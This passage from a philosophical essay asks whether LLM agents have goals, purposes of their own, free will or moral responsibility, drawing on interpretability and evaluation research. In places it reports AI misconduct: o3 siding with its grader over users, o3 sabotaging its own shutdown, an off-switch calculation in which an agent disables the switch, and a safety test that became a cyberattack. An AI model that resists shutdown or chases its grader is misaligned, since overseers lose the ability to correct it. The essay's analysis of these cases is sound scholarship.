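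Researchers have also looked inside networks for representations. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello. It was given only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from the first network's activations. At best the probe was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of the squares, compared with about a quarter when the first network had random weights. This result alone shows only that the activations contained the information. But when the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different position, the network began to predict moves that were legal in that position, which shows that it was using the information to choose its output.

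Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a full language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal feature corresponding to Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

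Such internal maps can be badly wrong in places. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent, a larger drop than we would expect from a driver with a sound mental map.

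List and Pettit can accept this, since they require a system's representations to be reliable only in normal conditions. How often an LLM agent has to operate outside those conditions is a practical question. An LLM agent can also keep information in text outside its network. After the timetable search, the text contains the line "08:15 to Leeds, £40". If the agent uses that line to choose a train, the line represents the train the way a sales report represents a company's market. The case for representation therefore seems strong, and stronger for LLM agents than for the networks inside them.

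### Where is the goal?

Goals are harder to find. Dai locates them in the user's prompt and in fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Both seem necessary. If we change "Leeds" to "York" in the prompt, the system buys a different ticket. But the prompt has this effect only because of fine-tuning, since a network that has only been pretrained may not carry out requests at all.

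Dung suggests that we can best predict the behaviour of such a network by treating accurate text prediction as its goal. But pretraining only adjusts a network to match existing text, and never rewards it for making later text easier to predict. The network certainly predicts text, but it is less clear that accurate prediction is a result it steers towards.

The stages after pretraining provide a better case. Arbel and colleagues think that rewarding models for solving long problems teaches them to back out of dead ends and try other approaches, and makes them inclined as well as able to pursue goals. But a reward doesn't determine exactly what a model learns to pursue. Similarly, a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may learn not to do it there but still do it in the bedroom.

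One way to find out what a model has learned is to offer it choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models hundreds of pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, repeating the questions and changing the order of the options. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*², chosen so that the formula

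P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²) )

fitted the model's answers as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has an average utility of 1, and each variance is 0.25, the model should choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time.

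The formula can't fit well if the answers go in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models gave more coherent answers, and the largest gave circular answers for fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes. On open-ended questions, the largest also picked the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

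Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such findings are very sensitive to the design of the experiment. Mazeika and colleagues had forced the models to choose between lives in different countries. When GPT-4o could also answer that it had no preference, the apparent ranking largely disappeared. We therefore can't conclude that a model prefers an option just because it picks one when no other answer is allowed.

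This is a serious problem for the claims about whose lives models value, but less so for the finding that larger models are more coherent. Random answers would form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, about a quarter of the time. Still, coherence isn't enough for a goal. An encyclopedia might consistently describe famine as worse than drought and drought as worse than drizzle without doing anything to prevent them. The results on open-ended questions come closer to showing that the preferences guide behaviour, but they also consist only of answers to questions.

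*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a goal that training had created and the prompt didn't mention. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever its grader approves of, which is usually also what its users want. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

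The design resembles the experiment in which Kenton and colleagues moved the mouse's cheese, because in both, two possible goals would lead to different actions. The result is good evidence that training can give a model a motivation beyond its instructions, but it doesn't show that the models people use are mainly trying to please a grader, since companies add safety training before releasing them.

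Models can also be tested on how fully they use their abilities to pursue a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) does this with tasks such as building a tower from blocks whose heights can be measured only imprecisely. It tests each model separately on parts of the task, such as estimating heights and carrying out a plan. It then uses the results to predict how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities, and compares that prediction with the model's actual performance. For example, a model that can estimate heights accurately by measuring each block several times might measure each only once and build a short tower. Its failure would then reflect something like a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. Most of the models fell short in this way, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect.

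That result counts against the view that models single-mindedly pursue whatever we ask for, but few people would pass such a test at the end of a work week. List and Pettit require only that a system normally acts to bring about what its motivational states specify.

So the system's goal depends on both the prompt and its training. The prompt specifies a ticket to Leeds, and training makes the system carry out prompts. Training also sets limits, which we might describe as the values of the assistant character. If a user asks the agent to pay with a stolen card, it may refuse, even though the prompt is equally clear. An employee's behaviour likewise depends on both her instructions and her standing habits. The mechanistic view doesn't address whether any of these goals are the model's own.

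### From giving advice to buying the ticket

The first version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could only produce text. That alone doesn't show that it didn't act, since a judge can send someone to prison by speaking. Barandiaran and Almendros note that, on the functionalist view, a model without a body could tell you to take an umbrella or signal to a car to close its windows. But Dung holds that a system has no efficacy if it only presents information and a person has to act on it.

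A chatbot may have a different problem with List and Pettit's third condition. Their robot keeps checking its table, but a chatbot that recommended a full train would not find out unless the user told it. An LLM agent can find out for itself. If its payment fails, the error message becomes part of the text, and the agent can try again or choose another train.

LLM agents also do this over much longer tasks. Arbel and colleagues report that, by early 2026, such agents had planned and hosted live events, beaten video games, and completed software tasks that take expert engineers nearly five hours. By the end of that year, the agents often finished jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent asked to organise a poetry reading has to choose a venue, decide whom to invite and deal with clashing dates, all decisions its user may never have thought about.

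Barandiaran and Almendros doubted that such systems could be reliable without a person to correct them. In their example, a machine that is 98 per cent accurate at following a recipe may still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step had a 98 per cent chance of success and every step had to succeed, the chance of completing 35 steps would be about 49 per cent (0.98³⁵). But this calculation applies only if the machine can't repair its mistakes. A programming agent can make many errors and still finish if it runs tests and fixes the code when they fail.

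We can compare a 2023 chatbot with a 2026 LLM agent on Dung's five dimensions. Dung gave language models without added tools no credit for autonomy or efficacy, and thought a chatbot's planning was severely limited if it couldn't carry anything over between conversations. We based the other scores on his criteria.

| Dimension | 2023 chatbot | 2026 LLM agent | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low | Medium to high | It meets obstacles and finds ways around them |
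| Autonomy | None | Medium | It carries on for many steps without a new prompt |
| Efficacy | None | Low to medium | It operates software directly |
| Planning | Low | Medium to high | Training rewards success on long tasks, and notes preserve the plan |
| Intentionality | Very low | Disputed | It can write out reasons, criticise them and change course |

How autonomous a language model is depends on what we count as starting to act. Dung says that ChatGPT acts only when prompted, and an LLM agent usually gets its task from a person too. But he credits video-game programs with minimal autonomy because they keep acting without further prompting, and an LLM agent does too. His higher level of autonomy requires a system to learn about its environment and form goals that its designers didn't intend. An agent that writes notes about what worked last time does some of this, although its weights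 normally stay the same.

Dung gives a low efficacy score to systems that a person supervises and a high score only to those that act directly on the physical world without help. Most LLM agents work through software, and many have supervisors. Efficacy is an odd guide here, because a system's score would rise if its supervisor left, even if the system itself stayed the same.

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on whether a system can reflect on its reasons. An LLM agent might write that the 08:15 is cheapest, notice that it arrives after the user's meeting, and choose the 07:05 instead. This reads like reflection, but Timaite and Castelle cite evidence that the explanations models give afterwards often have a doubtful connection to what produced their answers. Reasons that a model writes down before acting are more promising evidence of reflection, as long as changing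 them would change what it does.

A 2026 LLM agent meets List and Pettit's standard for agency more easily than their robot, which could only keep bottles upright. A text-only chatbot is a borderline case.

### What would change the critics' minds?

The critics who still deny that language models are agents mostly reject that standard. Barandiaran and Almendros say openly that, from the standpoint of what they call computational representationalism, language models can "comfortably" be characterised as agents. They prefer an account on which a system must meet three other conditions:

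- **Individuality:** it produces or maintains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- **Normativity:** its own needs determine what counts as success or failure for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its interaction with the environment, and doesn't merely react.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and it will die without food, so sugar is good for it. ChatGPT would not decay if it answered badly. Engineers maintain it, and its standards of success came from a training process they set up. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools and memory move LLM agents part of the way towards the third condition. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". On their account, people supply much of what makes talking to it feel like a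 real conversation, as we do when we imagine an absent friend's replies.

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They say that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but models trained on long problems often go back and correct themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros would still object that the standard of correctness comes from outside the model.

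A system that had to keep itself going would be stronger evidence against Barandiaran and Almendros. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people would own but AIs would run. Each company would hold money and computing power, and would "die" if it ran out. An LLM agent that had to earn enough to pay for its own servers would have something at stake when it failed. Barandiaran and Almendros might answer that it still doesn't build its own parts. But they also hold that human agency depends on habits that sustain one another, and not only on metabolism. A language model whose habits changed and reinforced one another through its own activity could meet that version of their condition without a living body.

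It also isn't obvious that an agent must maintain itself. A patient in intensive care may depend on machines for every breath and still decide who will inherit her house. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that her habits and sense of identity remain. That seems right, but then the organisation of her mind makes her an agent, which is close to what a functionalist would say.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described systems like ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doubts that they are agents at all, because for something to be an agent, some things must be "up to" it. She explains an agent's autonomy through the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea of "indeterminate determinability". When we see the front of a house, we don't know what the back looks like, but we still expect it to look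 like the back of a house. Similarly, she seems to mean that an agent's next action isn't fixed in advance, but it can't be just anything.

Drawing tokens at random isn't enough for this, since a roulette wheel's next number is open too. In their later paper, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil required an agent's actions to depend on its individual history and to change what it can do in future. To test this, we could give two copies of an LLM agent different work for a month, let each keep notes and write its own tools, and then set them the same new task. If the copies approached it differently because of what each had learned, and each had gained abilities that nobody had planned, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would have a reason to reconsider. If the differences disappeared once we cleared a single file, they might reply that the history belonged to the file. But that reply isn't decisive, because a person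 who lost all her memories would also lose much of her individual history.

Timaite and Castelle object to looking for agency inside a system at all. They hold that something is an agent when other people treat it as accountable. Languages with ergative marking show part of this in their grammar. In these languages, the word for "boy" takes a different ending in "the boy threw a rock" than in "the boy fell". On Timaite and Castelle's view, anthropologists can study how speakers assign agency, but would be mistaken to try to measure how much agency the boy has.

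They suggest three questions for people who use AI agents: would you blame or praise the agent for what it did, would you treat it as able to answer for its actions, and would you give it a gift and expect one in return? In 2025 they thought such ideas still sounded absurd, partly because models didn't keep learning, so blaming one would achieve nothing. Their view would therefore change if people or the law consistently held AI agents accountable, but a laboratory test of goals or planning would not be enough to change it.

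Timaite and Castelle's relational theory explains well why people can disagree about a chatbot they have all used, but it has more trouble explaining how anyone could be mistaken. They compare researchers who look for hidden intentions in language models to witch-doctors using divination, which suggests that the researchers have found something that isn't there. Yet they also say that, on this theory, language models are agents for those researchers. If treating something as an agent were enough to make it one, the researchers couldn't be wrong. Timaite and Castelle also note that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate, which they describe as licensing a limited kind of agency. But a car that lost its permit could still detect pedestrians and brake for them, and the mechanistic view is about those abilities.

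## Can a language model have purposes of its own?

On the volitional view, an agent differs from a tool in having original purposes, and a person can also judge which desires are worth acting on. Dai denies that language models can have such purposes or make such judgments, for three main reasons: a model has no intrinsic desire to be a particular kind of agent, producing an answer doesn't change the model, and others wrote the document that states its values. In Dai's view, greater capability wouldn't change this, because having a purpose is separate from being good at things.

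Dai also says that nobody can verify or falsify claims about original purpose or strong evaluation in AI. If so, she can conclude that we have no good reason to believe AI has them, but not that it lacks them. We can't observe other people's purposes directly either, so we infer them from what people do over time. We can ask what comparable evidence about a model would look like.

### A desire to be honest

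Some developers are trying to give their models the kind of desire that Dai says they lack. Anthropic, for example, now trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which it wrote mainly for Claude. The document uses words such as "virtue" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts and thinks some humanlike qualities may be desirable in a model. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic hoped that Claude would come to hold the values in the document as its own. But it also acknowledged that training on the document influences whether Claude agrees with it, so Claude's agreement is not strong evidence that the document is right.

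The same caution applies to an experiment on four Claude models. According to a separate summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, each model was given the constitution's full text 25 times and asked each time whether it endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview began every answer with "yes", but a model trained on a document praising rudeness might endorse that document just as reliably. The models also had to name the weakest provision. That is a better question because a good answer might rely on a standard that the document didn't supply.

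Actions would be better evidence. Suppose an LLM agent is preparing a company's accounts and finds that its own earlier mistake overstated the profits. If such agents regularly reported mistakes like this, even when nobody would have found out and the situation was unlike anything in training, we would have some reason to say they cared about honesty. We can't assume agents would do this. Anthropic itself says Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and in the experiments on o3, reinforcement learning without safety training made the model side more with its grader.

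Dai asks for too much here, because an agent might care about honesty without wanting to be an honest agent. It might correct the accounts because investors would otherwise lose money, just as Meijer's rescuer was thinking about the drowning child. To be a strong evaluator, it would have to be able to judge that hiding the mistake was wrong, not only that the auditors might notice.

### Choices that change the chooser

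Dai's second reason is that running a model once doesn't update its weights, so a chatbot that recommends honesty in one conversation is no more honest in the next. By contrast, a man who decides not to drink tonight may find it slightly easier to refuse tomorrow, so his choice affects what he becomes.

This is less clearly true of an LLM agent with a memory. Suppose an agent waits two days before telling a client about a missed deadline, and afterwards writes in its notes: "She could have found another supplier. Tell clients about delays immediately." If it reads this note before every later job and acts on it, a judgment about its past conduct has changed how it behaves. The system that deals with clients has changed, even though the model's weights are the same. Still, the note is more like a written reminder than a habit, because the agent may follow it and remain just as inclined to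 delay.

Further training could change the inclination too. Dai anticipates this and replies that the weights would still encode only representations of the world, without any self-perception. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) suggests otherwise. The researchers trained models on examples of choosing risky gambles, without any description of that behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models said they were inclined to take risks. The weights therefore held some information about the models' own dispositions. That doesn't amount to self-regard, since nothing in the experiment suggests that the models minded having this disposition.

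In ordinary training, developers choose the examples and the rewards, so they decide what the model becomes. They could instead let the model review a month of its own conversations, reject those in which it had flattered someone, and use the rest to train its next version. Its judgments about its own conduct would then shape its later character, which is roughly how Aristotle thought people become good. Dai concedes that Anthropic's 2022 method, in which a model criticises its own drafts using a set of principles, might approximate strong evaluation. Her remaining objection is that people wrote those principles.

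### Values from somewhere else

Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, describes helping to write the current constitution as an Anthropic employee, and Anthropic also credits several Claude models with contributions. The models' involvement doesn't make much difference, because an earlier model's contribution still comes from outside a later one. But people don't write their own first principles either. Taylor thinks we learn the language of strong evaluation from our communities. On his account, if values that others put into words could never become ours, nobody would have values of their own.

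In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä give a more careful version of the argument from origin. They allow that a robot might have every capacity a moral agent needs, but argue that its history would still deprive it of autonomy. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's thought experiment about two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because she has come to value her work above everything else. Beth cares about other things too, until her dean has her secretly brainwashed into having Ann's values. Beth now thinks and works just like Ann, but her devotion doesn't seem to be her own, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to decide what to value. Hakli and Mäkelä think engineers do something similar when they give a robot its values.

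List's comparison of designers with parents suggests that a model's purposes could be its own even if its designers instilled them, since we don't treat an adult's decisions as the parents' decisions. Evolution also gave us many concerns we didn't choose, such as our attachment to our families. Nobody could have chosen all of their values, since they would have needed some values to make the first choice.

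Beth's case also differs from the robot's because the dean overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a new robot has none to override. Mele invented another case that is closer to the robot's. A goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg and arranges its atoms so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, reflects on his values and performs the action for his own reasons. Some philosophers think Diana's plan makes Ernie unfree. Others reply that he is as free as a man with exactly the same life whose egg came about by chance. As a view about whether Ernie's purposes are his own, the second seems more plausible to me, because he may love his daughter even if Diana planned that too.

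Developers have far more control over a model than parents have over a child. They can test thousands of copies, find an answer they dislike, and retrain the model until the answer changes. If parents could edit their daughter's values every night, we might well doubt that her values were her own, even if each edit improved them. But we would doubt it because her parents could still overrule her judgment, not because they had influenced her in the first place. Retraining a deployed assistant is therefore more like Beth's case than the original training is, if the assistant already had values of its own.

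Who a purpose belongs to now is therefore a separate question, and Taylor's test is whether we could still attribute it without mentioning designers or users. Suppose Anthropic's managers stopped caring about honesty tomorrow but didn't retrain Claude. Claude would presumably still refuse to write the same fraudulent letters. Unlike the payroll computer, it wouldn't be doing something different just because somebody wanted something different from it. But Pettit's robot would pass this test too, so passing it is not enough to show that anything matters to a system.

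### "It only samples tokens"

The engineer Joseph Keshet argues that the way language models produce text rules out the kind of agency that responsibility requires. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
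2. To commit itself, an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" is the philosophical term for being about something. If I think there is a dog in the yard, my thought is about a dog, and I am mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken about anything. Keshet calls my thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Taylor makes a close distinction between original and derivative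 purpose, while Keshet's is about meaning.

To support the first step, Keshet compares someone who lies on purpose with someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure. The lie, unlike the seizure, expresses a commitment, though a bad one. To support the second, he describes a person who intends to keep a promise and can later recognise whether she has kept it. Both steps are plausible. Pettit could accept much of this, since he thinks persons can give their word and answer for it.

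The fourth step is the controversial one. Keshet grants that sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt, but argues that random variation isn't choice. He shares Timaite and Castelle's worry that a model trained on text has only words to go on, and adds that models with image or sound inputs still rely too heavily on text. He is also unpersuaded by models that reason in writing before answering. He says they produce the reasoning in the same way and select among candidate answers by how likely, consistent or highly scored they are.

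Keshet is right about randomness. If I toss a coin to decide whether to lie to you, the coin doesn't make the lie any more my own. But the randomness doesn't count against models either. An LLM agent can work with the temperature set close to zero, which leaves almost no randomness. Even at a temperature of 1, the draw often makes little difference. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay with a stolen card, and the token that begins a refusal scores 7 points more than the token that begins the payment. The refusal token is then exp(7), or about 1,100, times as probable. To explain the refusal, we need to know why its token scored so much higher, which sampling doesn't explain.

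The claim that a language model "only samples tokens" is true, but it describes the system at one level. A judge's neurons only pass on electrical signals, and it doesn't follow that she hasn't weighed the evidence. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call someone who argues this way a "just an X" sceptic. They also make a much stronger claim, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, criticise their observation that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts with language models. A better chatbot might just produce a longer-lasting illusion.

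A system can have a higher level of description without making choices at that level, so we need evidence from inside the network. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model was preparing for a word several tokens away while producing one token at a time, which is a modest kind of planning but not commitment.

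Keshet's description of training is also incomplete, because it fits only pretraining. He says that sampling plays no part in training and that a model learns without correcting its own output. In reinforcement learning, which Butlin thinks can produce agents, a model samples whole answers and training adjusts it according to how good they are.

Keshet replies to four objections, the first of which is Dennett's. Keshet says that we may predict a system successfully by treating it as having beliefs, but that this doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. List could agree, since he treats successful prediction only as evidence.

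Keshet's reply to functionalism is weaker. He argues that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists define mental states by their causal roles inside a system, so they agree that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough. If a system's states need more than the right internal organisation to mean something to it, Keshet has to explain what else they need, and he says only that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis.

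Compatibilists think an action can be free even if earlier events caused it, as long as the agent was responding to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But a model's behaviour can involve both. When the LLM agent chooses an earlier train because the cheapest one arrives after the user's meeting, its network is using statistical patterns, and the agent is also responding to a reason. It is harder to say whether the agent recognises the reason *as* a reason.

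Finally, models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and defend breaking them in another, without treating either claim as binding. I think this is his best reply. A barrister also argues for both sides, but she has promises of her own to keep, while the usual chatbot has none because nothing it undertakes in one conversation carries over to the next. An LLM agent with a memory could record a promise to deliver a report by Friday, turn down a more profitable job to keep it, and explain itself if it failed. It would then behave much more like something with commitments, although it would use the same sampling procedure as the chatbot.

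### What models can detect in themselves

A model could hardly regard its outputs as its own if nothing in it distinguished what it meant to write from what it didn't. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. In one trial, the model reported a thought connected with loudness or shouting before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text.

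The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials, even with the most favourable settings. But they never reported an inserted thought in the 100 trials where there wasn't one, so the successes weren't lucky guesses.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. This result counts against Keshet's claim that nothing like ownership is involved in a model's outputs, since the model seems to have used its earlier states to judge whether it had intended the word. It also shows that researchers can easily mislead a model about what it intended.

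People also make mistakes about their own reasons. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. So an unreliable view of one's own mind doesn't rule out being a person.

A model's account of itself can also describe the conventional method instead of the one it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the answer and working out its last digit separately. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

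Strong evaluators must have some awareness of their motives, judge them by a standard of worth, and be able to act on the judgment. These experiments concern only the first of these abilities. The man who realised that what he called tact was cowardice both noticed a motive and judged it. We could get closer to Taylor's question by inserting a pattern for flattery while a model was assessing somebody's business plan. If the model reported an inclination to flatter, rejected it as unfair to someone about to invest her savings, and gave a frank assessment because of that judgment, the result would look much more like strong evaluation. Lindsey's experiments make this seem testable, but we can't predict the result from them.

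### Must an agent be alive?

Even a model that passed that test might not care about anything. The philosopher Tom Cochrane thinks caring is connected with life. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), he argues that perceiving and thinking are tasks, so whether AI agents have minds depends on whether they have goals of their own. He accepts that they develop complicated and unexpected sub-goals, but says people set the goals that ultimately drive them. In football, running past a defender makes sense only because the player wants to score. Likewise, he argues, an AI's sub-goals mean nothing apart from the human aims behind them.

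Cochrane holds that an agent that truly has goals has them in order to promote things it cares about, as when a hungry person goes out for a sandwich. Living things can generate such goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that keep rebuilding their bodies. In *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, Heylighen (2026) likewise traces good and bad to an organism's need to maintain itself, as Barandiaran and Almendros did with their bacterium.

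Sub-goals can persist after the goals that produced them are met. Someone may take up running to lose weight and keep running for pleasure long after losing it. Training can also leave a model with tendencies that no one wanted, such as o3's tendency to side with its grader, so people don't set every goal that drives an AI. But an unintended tendency may not be a purpose either. Badly aligned wheels can make a car pull to the left without anyone intending it, and the car has no purpose in doing so.

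Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (October 2026) describes a more suggestive case. MIT researchers put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a virtual island without a specific task. The agents began to invent challenges for themselves, which the researchers thought had the hallmarks of play. Cochrane could answer that training on human writing had taught the model what explorers on islands do. We might test whether a challenge had become a goal for its own sake by checking whether an agent returned to it after an interruption or gave up something else to finish it.

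Cochrane's emphasis on life also has to allow for goals that endanger it. A hunger striker may care more about a prisoner's release than about her own survival. Cochrane can say that the striker could only have come to care about anything because she is a living being, but this doesn't show that caring could have no other source. Saying that nature itself has purposes doesn't help. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, argues that modern evolutionary biology should do without that idea. Cochrane doesn't need it, since a cat can want a mouse even if evolution has no purposes.

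The philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees with Cochrane about present AI systems, but for a different reason. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), he argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that these come from outside the systems, even when the systems pursue goals their developers didn't want. Shea denies that only biological organisms could have purposes of their own. He sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop in that direction, and thinks people can still decide to keep them as tools instead.

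Shea's position seems the most reasonable of these. It explains why a misaligned goal isn't automatically an original purpose, and it doesn't require a system to be made of cells. We still need to know what would make a persistent goal matter to the system. If that requires feeling, then whether a model has purposes of its own depends on whether it is conscious, and behavioural tests may never settle that.

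### Free will without original purpose

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, avoids this problem by asking only what we need to assume to explain a system's behaviour. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he argues that some LLM agents have "functional free will", which requires a system to have goals, face genuine alternatives and control its actions through its intentions. He builds on Dennett and List. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) likewise argues that we should look for good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an agent that can choose, rather than for a mysterious property or an unpredictable algorithm.

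Martela's two examples are an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik and Voyager, an LLM agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager proposes its own next task, writes a program to carry it out, and saves the program for later use if it works. If it has a pickaxe and is near iron, it may propose mining the iron before exploring further. Martela thinks the only workable explanation of this behavior is that Voyager has goals and alternatives, and that its intentions guide what it does.

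Voyager is the better example, because Martela decided what Spitenik can do. But Voyager's designers instructed it to discover as many different things as possible, so Cochrane would say that even the tasks it proposes serve a human aim. That doesn't refute Martela, because functional free will concerns how a system selects its actions, and a system could have it without any original purpose. Similarly, an employee can choose freely between two ways of completing a job that her manager gave her.

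Martela says that functional free will does not imply consciousness or that intentions can alter physical chains of causes. He also says that an AI has no moral compass unless someone programs one into it. His argument therefore extends the mechanistic view. Taylor could accept all of it and still deny that anything matters to Voyager.

### Does seeking power require a will?

Some AI researchers worry that advanced systems will try to gain power over people. Dai says these researchers assume the volitional view without noticing. She thinks they slip from evidence that AI is becoming more capable to the conclusion that it will have desires of its own.

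The usual argument for this worry, known as instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on that conclusion. The argument is that certain means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, are useful for a wide range of goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Staying on is useful for fetching the coffee even if the robot doesn't value its life and didn't choose its goal.

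Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a job, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. It loses 0.05 points if it disables the switch. It can expect 0.8 points if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 if it disables it. An agent that maximises its expected points will disable the switch, whether or not anything matters to it. If it also gets 0.9 points for stopping when asked, it can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if it leaves the switch alone, so it will leave it alone. The result depends on the agent's goals and options, and the calculation doesn't involve strong evaluation.

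Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Dai cites as an example of the slide, is about systems that are highly capable, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. A mechanistic agent could meet all these conditions. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, but still regards power-seeking and self-preservation as structural features that people will have to manage. Cochrane's own example of unexpected sub-goals is an OpenAI safety test that turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If he is right that the agents had no goals of their own, then AI systems can carry out a cyberattack without having such goals.

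Dai's charge does fit some ways of thinking about AI. *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, criticises a "creature frame" in which people expect any intelligent system to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints, because animals do. Predicting that AI will resent its servitude requires something like the volitional view. Heylighen makes the opposite mistake. He infers from present AI's lack of sentience that controlling it is a much less severe problem than people think, but the agent with the off switch isn't sentient either.

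We may also doubt instrumental convergence itself. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that its definition has always been too vague to support clear predictions, and that the best interpretation of it predicts AI behaviour poorly. Small changes to the points in the off-switch example do reverse the result, so we need evidence about what particular systems do, such as Palisade's finding that o3 often sabotaged its own shutdown.

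Dai is right that the argument needs more than capability, since a system might answer every question in physics correctly without trying to bring anything about. But the other thing it needs is goal-directedness, which developers are deliberately building into LLM agents so that the agents carry on when they meet an obstacle.

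## Could a language model be morally responsible for what it does?

An LLM agent that carries on when it meets an obstacle may harm somebody on the way to its goal. It doesn't follow that the agent deserves blame, since the toddler who pulled the handbrake lever also acted intentionally. List and Pettit therefore set further conditions, which Dai uses to test AI systems. An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if and only if it meets all three:

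- **Normative significance:** the choice is a moral one, in which the agent could act well or badly.
- **Judgmental capacity:** the agent understands enough, and has enough evidence, to judge its options morally.
- **Relevant control:** the agent can choose between the options.

The toddler lacks judgmental capacity. A passenger who sees that a car with failed brakes is about to hit a cyclist can judge the situation but has no control over it.

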